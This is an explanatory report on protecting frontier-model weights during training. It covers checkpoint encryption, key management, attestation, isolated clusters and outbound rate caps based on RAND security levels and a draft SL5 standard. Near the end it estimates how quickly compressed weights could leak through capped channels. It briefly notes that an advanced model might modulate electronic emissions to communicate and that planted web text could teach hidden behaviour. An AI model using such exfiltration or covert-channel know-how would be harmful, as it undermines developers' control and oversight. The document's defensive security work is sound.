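- Engineers read checkpoints to find faults. Salpekar and colleagues run the same short training job on many servers and compare the resulting checkpoints, which exposes a server that miscalculates.
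- Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its outputs, need to see its internal values as it runs, and often the weights as well.
- Before customers can use the model, a conversion job reads the weights and writes them in a compact format for serving. For the example model, that makes a 2 TB copy without optimizer state.

Apart from restarts, most of these uses need only the weights. ByteCheckpoint writes weights and optimizer state to separate files, so a storage system could at least give them different permissions.

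Some jobs that read checkpoints also create more copies. Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it for a new number of accelerators and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the data as it loads, so it doesn't need a second stored version.

### Counting the copies at one moment

Suppose the example model is 27 days into a 54-day run on 16,384 accelerators that together hold 32 working copies. The developer saves a checkpoint to storage every 19 minutes and also keeps the latest one in host memory, in a peer's memory and on local disks. It retains every checkpoint from the past 24 hours and one from each earlier day. Two evaluation jobs are running.

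| Location | Complete copies of the weights | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, working weights | 32 | 64 TB |
| Accelerators, main weights and running averages | 1 | 12 TB |
| Host memory | 1 | 12 TB |
| Peer memory | 1 | 12 TB |
| Local disks | 1 | 12 TB |
| Parallel file system, past 24 hours | 76 | 912 TB |
| Object storage, one per earlier day | 26 | 312 TB |
| Evaluation machines | 2 | 4 TB |
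| Total | 140 | about 1,340 TB |

Storage holds 102 of the 140 copies, and these are also the easiest to steal whole. Each copy in accelerator memory spans 512 accelerators, so an intruder would need to reach 64 servers to assemble one. In storage, a single system's permissions protect the same weights.

The retention rule therefore matters more than anything else in the table. If the developer kept only the latest three checkpoints and one for each earlier day, the total would fall to 67 copies and about 460 TB, but engineers who discovered a fault late might have to repeat up to a day of training. If the developer kept everything, as ByteDance does, storage alone would hold about 2,050 checkpoints, or 25 PB.

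The real number would be higher, because the table leaves out the redundant data that storage systems keep in case a disk fails, any fine-tuned versions, and any data that earlier jobs left on local disks.

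## How can checkpoints be encrypted, and who should be able to read or copy them?

Most copies of the example model are in storage. If the developer encrypts them, a thief who gets past the storage system's permissions also needs the keys. The developer then has a small set of keys to guard instead of a petabyte of files, and has to decide which machines and people can use the keys.

### How envelope encryption works

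A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, which is a random number of, usually, 128 or 256 bits. A developer could encrypt every checkpoint with one key. But every machine that saves or loads a checkpoint would then need that key, and replacing it after a leak would mean re-encrypting the whole store. Envelope encryption avoids this with two layers of keys. A server saves its shard in three steps:

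1. It generates a new random key, called a data key, and encrypts the shard with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls their use. The system encrypts the data key with a master key, an operation called wrapping, and sends back the result.
3. The server writes the encrypted shard and the wrapped data key to storage, then erases its own copy of the data key.

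To read the shard later, a machine sends the wrapped key to the key management system, which checks the machine's permissions, unwraps the key and returns it. The master key never leaves the system. Careful operators keep the master key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them.

This makes the master key easy to replace. In the example run, each of 2,048 servers writes one shard per checkpoint, so the 102 checkpoints in storage halfway through the run have about 209,000 wrapped keys, which total about 13 MB. The system can rewrap those keys without re-encrypting the 1.2 PB of checkpoints. Rewrapping doesn't protect checkpoints whose data keys a thief already has.

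A developer could also encrypt a whole checkpoint with one data key, which takes a single wrapping request per save, but each of the 2,048 servers would then briefly hold a key to all 12 TB. With one key per shard, a compromised server has the key only to the 6 GB it wrote, data that was already in its memory. This takes about 8.4 million wrapping requests over 54 days, in bursts of 2,048 every 19 minutes.

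### How to detect a changed checkpoint

Authenticated encryption also reveals tampering. Its most common form, AES-GCM, computes a 16-byte tag from the key and the encrypted data. The reader repeats the computation and rejects the data if the tags differ, so an intruder can't alter a stored shard undetected.

AES-GCM needs a different number, called a nonce, for each encryption under the same key. A repeated nonce can expose data and let an attacker forge authentication tags. Servers don't have to coordinate their nonces if they use a new key for every shard. AES-GCM also can't encrypt more than about 69 GB in one operation, so a developer has to split a 12 TB checkpoint anyway.

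A valid tag shows only that somebody with the data key wrote the shard. An intruder who can get new data keys wrapped could swap in a forged shard, and one who can only move files could replace today's checkpoint with last week's. To prevent both, the training program can sign a manifest that lists every shard in the checkpoint with its tag and training step. A loading job then checks the signature, compares each shard with the manifest, and compares the step with a record kept outside the storage system.

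These checks don't detect errors that occurred before encryption. In a fault that Meta's engineers described, 32 weights jumped to absurd values, but a tag on that checkpoint would still have been valid.

### Who can still read the weights

The storage service, the server or the accelerator can do the encrypting. The choice determines which machines still handle readable weights.

| Who encrypts | Where the weights are still readable | Thefts it prevents |
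|---|---|---|
| Storage service | Accelerators, servers, storage service | Stolen or discarded disks |
| Server | Accelerators, servers | Copying from the storage service or its backups |
| Accelerator | Accelerators | Copying by whoever controls the server |

Most cloud storage services encrypt files by default but decrypt them for anyone with permission to read them, so a thief who steals an authorized login gets readable weights. If the developer rents the storage, the provider's systems can read the weights too. From SL3 upward, RAND bars every third-party service from access to the weights. Read strictly, this rule requires developers who rent storage to encrypt checkpoints before uploading them.

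When the server encrypts checkpoints, the 102 stored copies are unreadable without the keys. The copies in peer memory and on local disks are also unreadable if the server encrypts them before sending them there. Of the 140 copies counted earlier, 36 remain readable: 33 in the accelerators, one in host memory and two on evaluation machines. An intruder in the management layer could still read all 36.

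Only encryption by the accelerator protects the copy of a checkpoint in host memory as well as the one in storage. Thiergart and colleagues require this inside a Weight Enclave. In their draft, each accelerator keeps its keys in a dedicated component that the server can't read, and re-encrypts any data before the server can reach it. Current chips only partly support this.

Weights also need encryption in transit. At SL2, RAND already forbids sending readable weights over an unencrypted channel, so a developer at that level using Meta's 100,000-GPU design would have to encrypt the transfers that restore a failed replica.

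### How long encryption takes

Each of the 2,048 servers must encrypt about 5.9 GB per checkpoint. A modern processor core can encrypt one to several gigabytes per second using its built-in AES instructions, so this should take one core a few seconds.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted file format for language models and reports timings for a prototype. Saving a table of weights of roughly 300 MB took 0.40 seconds without encryption and 0.61 seconds with it. The encryption itself took only 0.046 of the extra 0.21 seconds, a rate of nearly 7 GB per second, though the paper doesn't give the number of cores. Most of the rest was spent copying the table into a second buffer before encrypting it.

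At that rate, including the copying, each server in the example run would need about 4 seconds per checkpoint. It can do this while training continues, and it has 19 minutes before the next save. Even if the developer saved at every training step, as ByteDance does, a 20-second step would leave plenty of time.

Loading matters more because training stops while it happens. The prototype took 108 seconds to load a 32-billion-weight model into a popular software library, compared with 21 seconds for the unencrypted file. That is about 1.3 extra seconds per gigabyte, or 8 seconds for one server's share of the example model. Over the 419 unexpected stops in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run, that delay would add up to less than an hour. Decryption took about an eighth of the loading time that Zhu and colleagues profiled, and most of the rest was again spent copying data and converting it for Python.

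These tests covered finished models on a single server with a hard disk, so applying the results to 2,048 servers is an extrapolation. But even if the work took ten times longer than estimated, each save would need only 40 seconds of it, in the background.

Protecting the keys is therefore a bigger obstacle than encryption speed, because anyone who can use them becomes a target. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's personal computer. The attackers exploited a flaw in a media program, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

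### How to release keys only to trusted machines

Meta's run stopped unexpectedly almost eight times a day, at any hour, so people can't approve every restart. The key management system has to check automatically whether a machine may have a key. A password stored on the server is weak evidence that it should, since an intruder who controls the server has the password too.

Attestation gives better evidence. As a machine starts, protected hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, then signs the list of fingerprints with an identity key built in by the manufacturer. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the data key in a form that only this machine can open. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to support attestation, so that whoever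 supplies sensitive data can verify the accelerator first.

This kind of attestation checks which software started, so it may miss an intruder who later exploits a bug in that software. Whoever maintains the approved list could add a program that copies the weights out, so the list needs as much protection as the keys. The same draft calls for dual authorization, in which two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one must come from the highest of five staff vetting levels. A developer can enforce this in software, or split a key so that neither person has all of it.

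One of RAND's SL4 rules fits training badly. Under this rule, protected hardware should generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key should exist only there. This works for a machine that answers users' questions, since the developer can load the model onto another machine if that one breaks. But a checkpoint has to remain usable after the machine that wrote it fails, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops in Meta's run. If the key were lost with the machine, the shard would be lost too. RAND wrote the rule for a program that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only its answers. A training program also has to output weights, and replacement machines need some way to obtain the keys.

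### How to restore into a different layout

If a run restarts on the same arrangement of servers, each server requests the key to its old shard. ByteDance's jobs often loaded checkpoints into a different arrangement, where a server needs pieces of several old shards.

AES-GCM makes it awkward to read only part of a checkpoint shard, because a reader has to process all the data under an authentication tag before it can trust any of it. If the writer encrypts a 5.9 GB shard in one operation, a machine that needs a small part must fetch the whole shard. Encrypting the shard in smaller chunks, each with its own tag, avoids this. With 4 MB chunks, a shard has about 1,500 of them, and the tags and nonces add only about 41 KB.

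The reader still receives a key that opens the whole shard. A developer could give each layer or expert its own key, but this would require more requests and wouldn't help much with evaluation jobs, which need all the weights. A central service could instead decrypt the checkpoint, rearrange it and send every machine its piece, but that service would handle all 12 TB in readable form and become the most attractive target for an attacker. It is safer for the service to hand out keys and for the machines to fetch and decrypt the data themselves.

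### What CryptoTensors offers, and what training still lacks

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, a widely used file format. Hugging Face designed Safetensors to replace older PyTorch files, which can run hidden code on any machine that loads them. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the weights follow.

Zhu and colleagues keep this structure and encrypt each table with its own data key. The publisher signs the header, which holds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags. This adds about a quarter of a kilobyte per table, or 178 KB for a 32-billion-weight model, and a program can still load one table without decrypting the others. The header also contains two access policies, one that the loading program checks on its own machine and one that a remote key service can check, using evidence such as an attestation report,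 before it releases the master key.

The format lets a company give encrypted files to customers, even through a public website, and control who can open them. Zhu and colleagues assume the key service is trustworthy and explicitly don't cover how to protect it or distribute keys, which are the hard parts for a frontier developer.

The key service also returns the master key. A machine that passes the check once can then unwrap every data key in the file, and in any other file under the same master key. During training, it would be safer for the key management system to keep the master key and release only the data keys each machine needs. The check on the loading machine adds little protection against an intruder, who could use a modified loader that skips it.

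Signing is harder during training too. A publisher signs a finished model once, whereas a training run writes 2,048 shards every 19 minutes. If every server had the signing key, an intruder on any of them could forge checkpoints. It would be better for one coordinating machine to sign a manifest covering all the shards.

The readable header reveals the model's architecture. The prototype also decrypts data in the server's memory and keeps it there for reuse, so an administrator could read it.

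The format can also encrypt only some tables. In the tests, encrypting a tenth of them slowed saving by about 5 percent. Partial encryption may suit a company that has fine-tuned part of a public model. A frontier developer trained every weight itself, and full encryption adds only seconds, so it has little reason to leave any unencrypted.

### How to delete a checkpoint by destroying its keys

The example run writes about 4,100 checkpoints and keeps only some of them. Deleting the rest reliably is difficult because storage systems keep redundant copies and snapshots, and solid-state disks can retain old data after a program overwrites it. If the checkpoints are encrypted, the developer can instead destroy the data keys, which total about 65 KB for one 12 TB checkpoint. This makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including any that the developer has lost track of.

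This works only if no usable copy of the keys survives on a server, in a reader's memory or in a backup of the key management system. If the file format stores the wrapped data keys inside the file, as CryptoTensors does, every copy of the file contains them, so the developer has to destroy the master key that wrapped them. If one master key covers the whole run, destroying it would delete every checkpoint. To delete checkpoints one at a time, the developer needs a separate wrapping key for each.

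Destroying keys also limits the damage from a later break-in. A thief who copied encrypted checkpoints in March and got into the key management system in June could decrypt only those whose keys still existed in June. Destroying keys does not protect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

The same speed is also a risk, because an intruder or a software bug could destroy every checkpoint in seconds. Cloud key services commonly wait days before destroying a master key, which gives the developer time to cancel a mistaken deletion. During that wait, however, anyone able to cancel the deletion could still recover the checkpoints.

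### How to let trainers write but not browse

Training servers write checkpoints constantly but read them only after a failure, so the storage system can let a server create new files for its own run without letting it list, read, overwrite or delete anything.

Cryptography can reinforce this rule. The developer gives the training servers a public key that can only wrap data keys, and keeps the private key that unwraps them in an HSM. An intruder on one of those servers who copied earlier checkpoints could not decrypt them. The servers could also wrap data keys without contacting the key management system, so saves would continue if that system went down. But anyone with the public key could encrypt a forged shard and wrap its data key, so the signed manifest is essential.

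A small restore service then handles all reads. When a server asks for a shard after a failure, the service checks the server's attestation, confirms that the run is restarting and that the scheduler assigned this shard to this server, and has the HSM unwrap the keys. It logs every request and must also count what each machine has received over time. RAND warns that code which returns a single weight on request can be run repeatedly until somebody has the whole model, and a service that returns single shards can be abused the same way.

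Training servers have no reason to browse the checkpoint store, so any attempt to do so is a useful warning sign. RAND suggests a similar trap at SL3, a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, although many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

The run comes to depend on the restore service. At SL3, RAND calls for any code that touches weights to be simple, to use as little outside software as possible, and to change only with two people's approval. At SL4, it adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours before a change takes effect, to give others time to notice a malicious one. If a bug in the restore service blocked a restart, waiting a day to deploy the fix would use up about 2 percent of a 54-day run. Developers therefore have a strong reason to rehearse restores before the run starts.

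An intruder who controls the scheduler could still collect the current weights from the accelerators. The restricted path protects the stored copies of those weights and of the developer's other models.

### When a copy needs approval

At SL3, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve any deliberate copying of the full weights. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the developer records each one. RAND's examples of deliberate copying are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a model for production.

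Requiring this approval for every checkpoint would be impractical, because the example run writes 76 a day. Requiring it for every evaluation would be just as impractical, since ByteDance's platform loaded checkpoints for evaluation about 109 times a day. A workable interpretation is to approve the storage location, the number of checkpoints it may hold and the evaluation program in advance, and to require individual approval only when a copy leaves the protected area or somebody wants to read the weights in a new way.

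Thiergart and colleagues require every program in a Weight Enclave to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, and they prohibit interactive coding environments. Many researchers now open checkpoints in notebooks to explore them, which these rules would prevent.

### RAND's storage and copying rules, level by level

The table summarizes RAND's main rules. Each level also includes those above it in the table.

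| Level | Where weights may be | Encryption and keys | Who can read or copy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in cloud data centres | At least 128-bit encryption, in storage and over untrusted networks | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of each access |
| SL2 | Only on servers, and never as an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Relevant employees, with a hardware security key; the developer blocks unauthorized copies or searches for them |
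| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less-secure uses | Keys on dedicated machines too | No ordinary read access, even for authorized staff; several people approve each full copy; at most 20 people can make one |
| SL4 | Protected setups, physically separate from everything else | Keys only inside protected hardware, where available | Third parties never; staff only through specialized hardware |
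| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices built for AI | No way to recover a lost key | Nobody may work on the system alone |

SL2's rules on keys and files matter more than its longer keys, because nobody can guess even a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. Under SL1, an engineer could leave the decryption key in a text file next to the checkpoint, while SL2 requires a key management system and authentication before each use. The SL2 ban on arbitrary files also rules out the common shortcut of copying a checkpoint to a personal folder to test something.

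At SL3, RAND would let staff work with weights in three ways. They can use reviewed functions that are hard to abuse, run their own code in an environment that strictly limits output, or work freely in a room with no outside connections. RAND suggests capping the second option at 100 people and the third at 50. Popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of the three, because it gives users the full weights.

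The experts disagreed strongly about these caps. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces ease the conflict by letting more people use a model while fewer can read its weights.

For SL5, RAND expects developers to train in the isolated network and use the HSM-like devices for finished models. These devices would store the weights themselves and allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind, and left open whether the devices should let GPUs synchronize weights during training. If training can't happen inside the devices, the developer would load the weights into them within the isolated network, and no other storage device could leave that network.

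### Can a training run survive without key recovery?

RAND's SL5 allows no backup way to recover any key that protects the weights, so if someone loses the key, the data is permanently lost. This makes sense because an attacker can abuse any recovery procedure, for instance by impersonating an employee who has lost a password. But one lost key could destroy a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

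Losing the master key is less dangerous while training continues, because the accelerators still hold the weights and the developer could write a new checkpoint under a new key within 19 minutes. The run would be lost only if it stopped before then. With an unexpected stop every three hours, the chance of that is about 10 percent. If the run can recover from memory after all but one failure every ten days, the chance falls to roughly 0.1 percent.

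Both figures assume that somebody notices the loss immediately. Write-only servers make this harder because they can keep wrapping data keys with the public key long after the private key is lost. The developer might discover the problem only at the next restart, when no readable checkpoint exists. To avoid this, the restore service should open a small test file after every save.

Once training has finished or stopped, a developer that loses a checkpoint's key has no running job from which to save a new copy, so it needs redundancy in the key itself. Splitting the key between two people, which is one way to require dual authorization, protects against theft but makes loss more likely, because both halves are needed to recover it. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this by dividing the key into several shares and letting the developer choose how many are needed to rebuild it. If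 that number is smaller than the total, the key survives the loss of a share.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two halves, both needed | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Splitting the master key into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it, protects against both theft and loss better than splitting it into two halves. These numbers are illustrative, and the advantage shrinks if the holders keep their shares in the same building or on the same model of device. The holders would guard the master key and its backup, while the restore service would handle routine restarts.

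It isn't clear that RAND would accept this. Its rule bars "alternative access or key retrieval systems", which clearly covers a help desk that can reset access. Spare shares are arguably part of the normal way to use the key, because nobody can get in with fewer than three. Without some such redundancy, the rule conflicts with Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 Standard, which lists availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. RAND ranks availability lower. At SL5 it would leave a production system down rather than let anyone connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair it.

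## Can a whole training cluster be isolated?

Encryption protects stored checkpoints, but accelerators can compute only with decrypted weights. In the example run, those weights are spread over 16,384 accelerators in 2,048 servers that exchange data constantly. A boundary inside the cluster would have to let almost everything through, so the developer has to put the boundary around the whole cluster and control what crosses it.

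At SL4, RAND requires weights to stay in a "protected setup" with a few managed connections to the outside. The setup can be a single device or an entire data centre. If it is a data centre, even the developer's own offices count as outside. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't provide this, though a more specialized one might.

In principle, pre-training is well suited to an isolated cluster, because the cluster needs to send out very little. Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues describe a frontier cluster that is already isolated, so the case for isolation rests mostly on calculation.

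### Which interfaces could host a training run

From SL3 upward, RAND's security levels bar staff from reading weights directly and offer three alternatives: vetted functions, an environment with capped output, and an isolated network.

RAND gives two fine-tuning functions as an example of vetted functions. One takes text already converted to numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes gradients for that output and returns gradients for the input. Researchers can score the output however they like on their own machines without seeing the weights. The approach works for small datasets, but pre-training would move too much data. If the model represents each token as 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, a step of 34 million tokens would send about 1.3 TB out through the two functions.

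RAND warns that an engineer could extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors) and returns the result. Many ordinary training tools do this, which also makes review difficult.

In the capped environment, staff can run any code next to the weights, but total output per year stays below a set fraction of the weights' size, such as 1 percent. RAND describes a server with one interface that accepts only code and data and another that returns at most 400 KB per hour. This design could host training if it were extended from one server to the whole cluster.

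Training can also run on the isolated network, as RAND expects at SL5. No storage device may enter or leave the room, so information can leak only if people memorize it or write it on paper. But everyone who needs to debug the run must be in the room, and RAND would admit at most 50 people.

RAND's numbers for the capped environment don't quite match. A limit of 400 KB per hour is about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second, so the "about 100 bits per second" in the text is probably a mistake for bytes. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. Together, 50 researchers could remove 600 GB in a year, which is more than a complete copy of the example model at 4 bits per weight. A developer therefore has to limit the total, whatever each person's quota is. RAND's SL4 rule does this with a hardware limit on the sum of all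 network connections.

### What has to be inside the boundary

The protected area includes more than the accelerators and their servers. Evaluation machines load complete weights, so they belong inside it. The management layer does too, because it connects to every machine in the run. If administrators worked on it from an ordinary office network, weights could leave through that connection.

The checkpoint store also has to be inside, even though its contents are encrypted. If a developer kept encrypted checkpoints in cheaper storage elsewhere, a thief who copied them would need only the keys, and a 256-bit master key is 32 bytes long. No practical limit on outbound data can stop 32 bytes from leaving, so the limit protects the weights only as long as the large files are behind it. The key management system and the service that restores checkpoints after a failure have to be inside for the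 same reason.

### How the draft SL5 Standard arranges the cluster

Version 0.1 of the draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, has two boundaries, one inside the other.

The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, where staff develop, train and use protected models. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. Air gaps have a mixed record against states. RAND's sources include a review by the security company ESET of 15 years of state efforts to cross them.

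The inner boundary surrounds each Weight Enclave, a subnetwork within a single facility where staff do training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on protected weights. Staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send code in and query a model through its interface, but they can't read its weights. A thief would have to get the weights across both boundaries. The draft in effect combines all three of RAND's substitutes, since the enclave runs only reviewed code, its output is capped, and the network around it is isolated.

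A cap on cables works only if data can't leave some other way. The draft therefore bans wireless devices and requires shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a state could record from a distance. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary those signals to communicate. They leave open whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building. For a run with 2,048 servers, only something close to a building is realistic.

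That is one reason to start early. The SL5 Task Force's description of its own work, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. The task force wants developers to be able to reach it within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if suitable buildings already exist.

### What signed code changes for engineers

Machines in a Weight Enclave run only programs on the developer's list of tested and signed software. The accelerators also check signatures, including those of the small programs that carry out a single operation such as a matrix multiplication.

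Checking each program separately is not enough, because an attacker who controls a server could run approved operations in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge many operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either method is practical for training.

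Configuration files need review too, because a signed training program might read one to determine what to save, what to print and where to send the output. If an intruder can edit that file, the signature on the program doesn't help much. The draft doesn't discuss this case, but a developer could sign the configuration together with the code.

These rules affect a run mainly when something needs changing. On ByteDance's platform, 17 percent of training incidents were restarts to change code or data. Inside an enclave, each new version of the code would have to be tested and signed before the run could continue. The ban on interactive coding would also stop engineers from opening a session on a failing machine to diagnose it.

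Research is less restricted outside the enclave, where the rest of the SL5 Network can run code that nobody has fully reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend this for automated research, in which protected models write and run experiments. Those experiments run on confined machines that have few privileges and can't access the protected weights. A researcher or a model could test a new optimizer on a small model there, and only a successful version would go through testing and signing for the main run. Any experiment that needs the protected weights has to follow the enclave's rules.

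### How to calculate the outbound cap

Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the cap. They say only that developers should set it from the model's size and the threat they face, so that stealing the weights takes unacceptably long. That amounts to a simple formula:

**Cap = S / (m × T)**

S is the size of the weights at the lowest precision a thief would accept, m is a safety margin, and T is how long the weights have to stay secret.

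RAND recommends assuming 4 bits per weight, which makes S 0.5 TB for the example model. It also recommends dividing that size by at least 10, and preferably more, partly because a thief might get dangerous capabilities from part of a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps a quarter of it, and partly because people will probably find better ways to shrink models. A margin of 10 leaves 50 GB. If the weights have to stay secret for two years, the cap is 50 GB divided by about 63 million seconds, or about 790 bytes per second.

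Two years is an assumption, chosen because a frontier model would probably be well behind the best models by then. The result matches one of RAND's examples for SL4, which suggests limiting output to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For 0.5 TB, that is 25 GB a year, or 790 bytes per second. Using the full 2 TB instead would make the cap four times looser.

Under the cap of 790 bytes per second, the 2 TB of weights would take 80 years to leave, and a 12 TB checkpoint would take about 480 years. The example run writes a checkpoint every 19 minutes, about 13 million times as fast as the cap would let one leave.

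The table applies RAND's various limits to the 50 GB copy.

| Limit | Data out per year | Time to leak 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 server, 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 14 years |
| SL3 quotas, 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 1 month |
| SL4, 5 percent of the 4-bit size per year | 25 GB | 2 years |
| SL5 isolated network, 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 1 month |

The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is stricter than it looks because it covers occasional transfers, not a permanent connection. Data should rarely leave the network, several people have to review and approve each removal, and the data travels on encrypted media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Even so, the fixed limit suits a larger model better than the example one, and a limit that scaled with model size would be safer.

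### How hardware can enforce the cap

An intruder who takes over the software that limits a connection's speed can remove the limit, so RAND wants the limit in hardware, for instance in a cable that can't carry data any faster. The cap of 790 bytes per second, or about 6,300 bits per second, is slower than a dial-up modem from the 1990s. A serial line, the simple type of cable that engineers still use to configure network equipment, carries about 960 bytes per second at its common speed of 9,600 bits per second, which is slightly over the cap.

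At SL4, RAND also recommends that all traffic between the protected setup and the outside pass through simple chips that can't run arbitrary code. These chips would accept only a short list of requests, such as a question for the model. RAND recommends that developers continually test the setup with software inside it that tries to contact the outside, and with a team that looks for ways to carry data out.

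Some common engineering habits would weaken the cap without anybody noticing. A backup cable doubles the rate if both cables can carry data at once. Keeping the same model in two enclaves also doubles it, because a thief could take a different half from each. If an enclave holds several protected models, the smallest one determines the cap.

### How much smaller could a stolen copy be?

The calculation depends on the smallest copy worth stealing, and recent research suggests that this may be smaller than the 4-bit copy RAND assumed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights by a factor of 16 and lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The same compression would shrink the example model to 125 GB, which would take five years to leave under the cap. A factor of 16 is well within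 RAND's margin, because going from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight and then adding a tenfold margin amounts to compressing the model by a factor of 40.

The paper's summary reports compression of up to 100 times, which would shrink the example model to 20 GB and the time needed to leak it to under ten months. The paper also suggests that 160 times may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights. At that ratio, the example model would shrink to 12.5 GB and could leak in six months. The evidence for 160 times is weaker, because it comes from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and not from a test of the restored model. But the larger models in these experiments seemed easier to compress, and frontier models are larger still. A developer who wanted two years of protection even at 160 times would need a cap of about 200 bytes per second.

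A slow leak also gives the security team time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a leak lasting *d* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*d*. If monitoring has a 1 percent chance per day of catching a two-year leak, fewer than one in a thousand would finish undetected. At 0.1 percent per day, almost half would. The cap is therefore much more useful to a developer who also monitors the traffic. Real detection chances are unknown and probably vary from day to day, but a thief still has to stay hidden longer when data leaves more slowly.

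### Does a training run's own output fit?

A developer needs to monitor a run from outside the enclave. Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues give sizes for the data involved, so the table uses plausible assumptions for the example run.

| Output | Assumption | Average rate | Share of a 790-byte cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training metrics, such as the error on each batch | 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes per 33-second step | 120 bytes per second | 15% |
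| Evaluation scores | 10,000 right-or-wrong results per checkpoint | 1 byte per second | 0.1% |
| Full evaluation answers | 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, once a day | 460 bytes per second | 58% |
| Hardware readings | 10 per accelerator every 30 seconds | 22 KB per second | 28 times the cap |
| Server logs | One 100-byte line per server per second | 205 KB per second | 260 times the cap |

The numbers researchers watch most closely and a daily sample of the model's answers fit easily, but raw machine data doesn't. Programs inside the enclave would have to read the logs and send out only a summary, such as which server failed and why. This works for routine faults, which automated tools handled almost entirely in Meta's Llama 3 run. Unusual faults are harder because nobody can know in advance which log lines will matter, so an engineer with the right clearance might have to enter the enclave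 to read the logs.

At SL4, RAND wants monitoring logs to travel over a one-way link to a separate isolated network, so that an intruder can't edit them. At 260 times the cap, an intruder could easily use such a link to carry weights out, so the developer would have to place the log store inside the same boundary as the cluster.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, explain that a language model can compress text to about a tenth of its size without losing a word, because it can predict most of what comes next. They reduced answers to between 3 and 4 percent of their original size by asking a model to rewrite its answers more concisely before compressing them. At that rate, the daily 40 MB of evaluation answers would leave the cluster in about half an hour. Both ends have to run the same small model. An engineer who needs the model's exact words still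 needs the original answer. Compressed data also looks random, so a device that checks outgoing traffic has to decompress it first.

Incoming training data can also break the cap on outbound data, because on an ordinary internet-style connection the receiving machine regularly sends back confirmations of what has arrived. The run reads about 130 MB per step, or 4 MB per second. With standard packets and one 40-byte confirmation for every two of them, the confirmations would total about 56 KB per second, 70 times the cap. The developer would need a physically one-way link, or could carry the data in on disks before the run starts. At 4 MB per second, 54 days of training text is about 19 TB, which fits on one or two large disks.

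Isolation doesn't make that text safe, because an attacker could plant passages on public websites to teach a model hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people to review anything the screening flags. They concede that no current method reliably detects such material from a sophisticated attacker.

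### Why the experts disagreed about rate limits

Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would do severe harm without preventing theft. RAND reported both positions without the detailed arguments for them and did not settle the question.

The experts may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. A public chatbot sends text to millions of people, so any cap low enough to keep a thief from extracting the weights in a useful time would also stop the service. A pre-training run has few outputs, and most of them are numbers, so a cap would disrupt it less. On this point, supporters of limits have the better argument for training clusters. There is also some sign that companies find limits workable elsewhere. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*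 (2025) recommends restricting every outbound channel of the servers that run models and reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data, though it doesn't show how tight those limits are.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works only if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If that stops being true, they say, the developer needs other controls.

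The assumption could fail for small models. If a developer decided that a model with 30 billion weights needed SL5 protection, its 4-bit copy would be 15 GB. The same margin and the same two years would give a cap of 24 bytes per second, or about four words each second. RAND warned in 2024 that rate limits might stop being workable if much smaller models became dangerous.

Heavy internal use could break it as well. The draft's main scenario is a company whose models do its AI research, and those models would run in the enclave. A thousand copies each writing 50 tokens per second would produce about 200 KB per second, 250 times the cap. Rewriting and compressing the output as Rinberg and colleagues did would still leave about nine times the cap.

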